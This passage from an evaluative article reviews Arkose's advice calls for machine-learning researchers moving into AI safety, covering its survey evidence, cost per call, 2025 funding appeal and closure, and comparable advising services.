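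The question also required participants to imagine what they would have done without the call. Someone already planning to change careers can make a reasonable guess, for example that finding the right fund on their own would have taken another two months. A newcomer who had never thought about AI safety has no such plan to compare with. The call might be the reason that person enters the field at all, which is a much larger effect than getting them there sooner, or it might have no effect because they soon forget about the subject.

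A comparison group would have helped with this. Arkose could, for instance, have delayed the calls of a randomly chosen half of the people who booked by six months and compared what the two halves did in the meantime. Without some such comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the calls from that of AI safety's growing popularity in computer science departments over the same period. Most of these problems make 78% look too high, but people can also underestimate a call's effect, since they can't foresee that a paper or an introduction will lead to a project a year later.

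### Six months later

Arkose sent participants a second, shorter form six months after their call. By the time it had held 223 calls, Arkose had received 12 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research that they would not otherwise have done.

These answers are better evidence than those on the first form, because people were describing things they had already done. Doing new research is also much closer to what Arkose wanted than feeling accelerated. But dozens of participants had probably passed the six-month mark by then, and those who had done something had more reason to reply. Even among people willing to reply, the true share applying for jobs could be from about 15% to 72%. Arkose did not report whether any of the five got a job, or whether some people had both applied for jobs and done new research.

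In its 2025 appeal, Arkose presented a graph of the six-month answers as evidence that professionals "take a variety of concrete actions" after a call. It shared a graph again in reply to a comment on its closing statement that asked whether it had tracked career changes and publications. Arkose did not state in either text how many people had answered or how many had taken each action.

Arkose could probably have collected more answers. Gates's two-question follow-up to the 2022 interviews had a 95% reply rate, though the interviewees had been paid for their time. Even a 50% reply rate from Arkose's participants would have produced far more than 12 answers.

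### Testimonials and private evidence

The testimonials on Arkose's home page show what kind of help people valued, but not how common good results were, because Arkose chose them. Brad Knox, the computer science professor, already knew that his research resembled work on alignment, and needed guidance on the community's culture and funding. He called the later effects "immense". Christian Schroeder de Witt, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, credited Gates with contacts that made a visit to Berkeley productive. Hannes Whittingham, a machine-learning scientist already planning to move into AI safety, came away with a series of practical steps. None of the eight named people said the call was what first interested them in AI safety.

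When asked about career changes and publications, Arkose said that its caution about data privacy made specific successes hard to share. Privacy is a good reason not to name people, but Arkose could still have published totals. Researchers publish under their own names, so Arkose could have counted the participants who had since written a safety paper and reported only the number.

Arkose offered interested donors summaries of calls with particularly high or low impact, and had earlier offered examples of calls that people found unhelpful. Funders may therefore have based their decisions on much better evidence than the published surveys.

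### What the calls cost

In its Manifund application, Arkose said it cost about $25,000 a month to run. It wanted $300,000 to operate for a year at its existing size and expected to hold at least 300 calls, which works out at $1,000 a call. The $300,000 would also cover the website and introductions. Arkose thought a larger budget would lower the cost per call, but doubted that it could use more than $383,100 within a year without losing focus.

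The cost of $1,000 per call depended on a faster pace than Arkose had managed. Arkose spoke to 311 people in about a year and a half, or roughly 200 a year. At that pace, the same budget would come to about $1,500 per call.

Past spending was probably higher still. Arkose's known grants were the $683,000 it received in 2023 and a later $10,000 "speculation grant", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund awards before completing its main selection process. If Arkose spent all $693,000, each of its 311 calls cost about $2,200, including several months of setup before the first call and the building of the website. Arkose had expected the 2023 grant to last until May or June 2025, so it had probably spent most of the money by the time it closed. Any other income or unspent funds would change the cost per call.

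Dividing $693,000 by the 126 people known to have reported acceleration gives $5,500 per person. At the projected $1,000 a call, the cost per accelerated person would be about $1,300 if 78% of all participants felt an acceleration, or $2,500 if only 41% did. A funder could use these figures to compare Arkose with a similar service that asked the same question in the same way. They are a poor measure of value, because someone who starts reading two weeks early counts the same as a professor who redirects a laboratory.

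The length of the accelerations gives a slightly better idea. If all 162 respondents averaged two months, as the first 86 did, Arkose brought forward about 27 years of involvement, at about $26,000 a year. That looks cheap beside Constellation's residencies, which paid experienced people $100,000 to $300,000 a year, but "involvement" need not mean full-time work. If people spent a quarter of their working time on it, each full-time year would have cost over $100,000, and at an hour or two a week it would have cost more than half a million. The researchers' pay would be an additional cost, though universities already pay their professors. The case for the calls therefore depends on how much work people did, which Arkose's published surveys did not measure.

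80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) uses careers as its measure instead. It estimates that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those people just 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, which a funder can change to see how the result changes. Nobody can do the same calculation for Arkose, because it did not publish how many participants went on to work in AI safety.

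### The appeal and the closure

On 8 May 2025 Arkose published an appeal, *Arkose may be closing, but you can help*. Arkose needed at least $200,000, which with its remaining money would pay for another year, and warned that it might otherwise have to wind down within weeks.

An earlier version of the post's title led one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum to think that the closure was already certain, and Arkose changed it. Another reader suggested raising the money on Manifund, where donors would get a refund if the total fell short. Arkose listed the project there, and one person was interested in pledging $8,000, or 4% of the minimum, if the project came close to its target. Arkose later marked the project as no longer seeking funding.

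Several funders had told Arkose that it was just short of their bar for a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, its main backer, designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. The fund's evaluators had been enthusiastic enough about Arkose in 2023, but by 2025 it needed a funder willing to cover most of a year's budget.

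In its closing statement, Arkose said that over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. It had little money left and little or no feedback, so it decided to close rather than change its work drastically in the hope of pleasing funders.

A commenter asked why funders had turned down a service with such positive survey results. Brook replied that the funders had given very little feedback, and often none. Brook wondered whether they feared that poor outreach would put senior people off AI safety, but called this "just a guess" and expected that several factors were involved. This concern is common. 80,000 Hours, for example, thinks the most capable people may be easier to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives, though it believes people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression.

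Other explanations fit the public record at least as well. The survey results were good but gave little evidence of what people went on to do. The response rate to outreach emails had fallen, the number of suitable people was limited, and Arkose's plans assumed many more calls than before. A funder who was unsure how much two months of acceleration was worth could reasonably have placed Arkose just below its funding bar without worrying about harm. Since the funders did not publish their reasons, this is also a guess.

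Arkose remained enthusiastic about this kind of outreach and thought the right team could still make a difference. Brook offered to talk to anyone considering a similar project. Arkose expected its website to stay up but be updated less often. One commenter believed that no other organisation was filling Arkose's niche, thought Arkose seemed to have been doing a good job, and wished funders had explained more.

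### What followed

Experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety can still get advice from several services. AISafety.com keeps a directory of free advisors, which Bryce announced in January 2025 because many people who wanted to work on AI safety did not know that advice calls existed. The 16 March 2026 version of the directory, *Advisors*, lists 21 active services and marks Arkose as inactive.

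The nearest equivalent is probably Successif, which advises experienced professionals who want to move into jobs reducing risks from AI. Successif's *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior people, or about two sessions each. Successif therefore gives people more time than Arkose did, but it focuses on career changes, whereas many of the professors Arkose spoke to could take up a safety project in their existing posts.

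Impact Academy offers experienced professionals career coaching, introductions and conversations with experts. SAIGE, which began in January 2026, offers one-to-one advice to mid-career and senior people in Germany. In *Open position* (2026), 80,000 Hours sought up to three more advisors for one-on-one conversations that are now largely about AI safety, which is also Arkose's subject.

No entry in the directory mentions sending unsolicited invitations to authors at machine-learning conferences, as Arkose did. But the entries are only a sentence or two long, and a service that contacts people who are not seeking advice could easily be missing from a directory for people who are. FAR AI, where Gates went after Arkose, runs alignment workshops where people can learn about AI safety and start projects together. These may reach some of the same researchers, but a workshop takes far more of a professor's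 time than a half-hour call.
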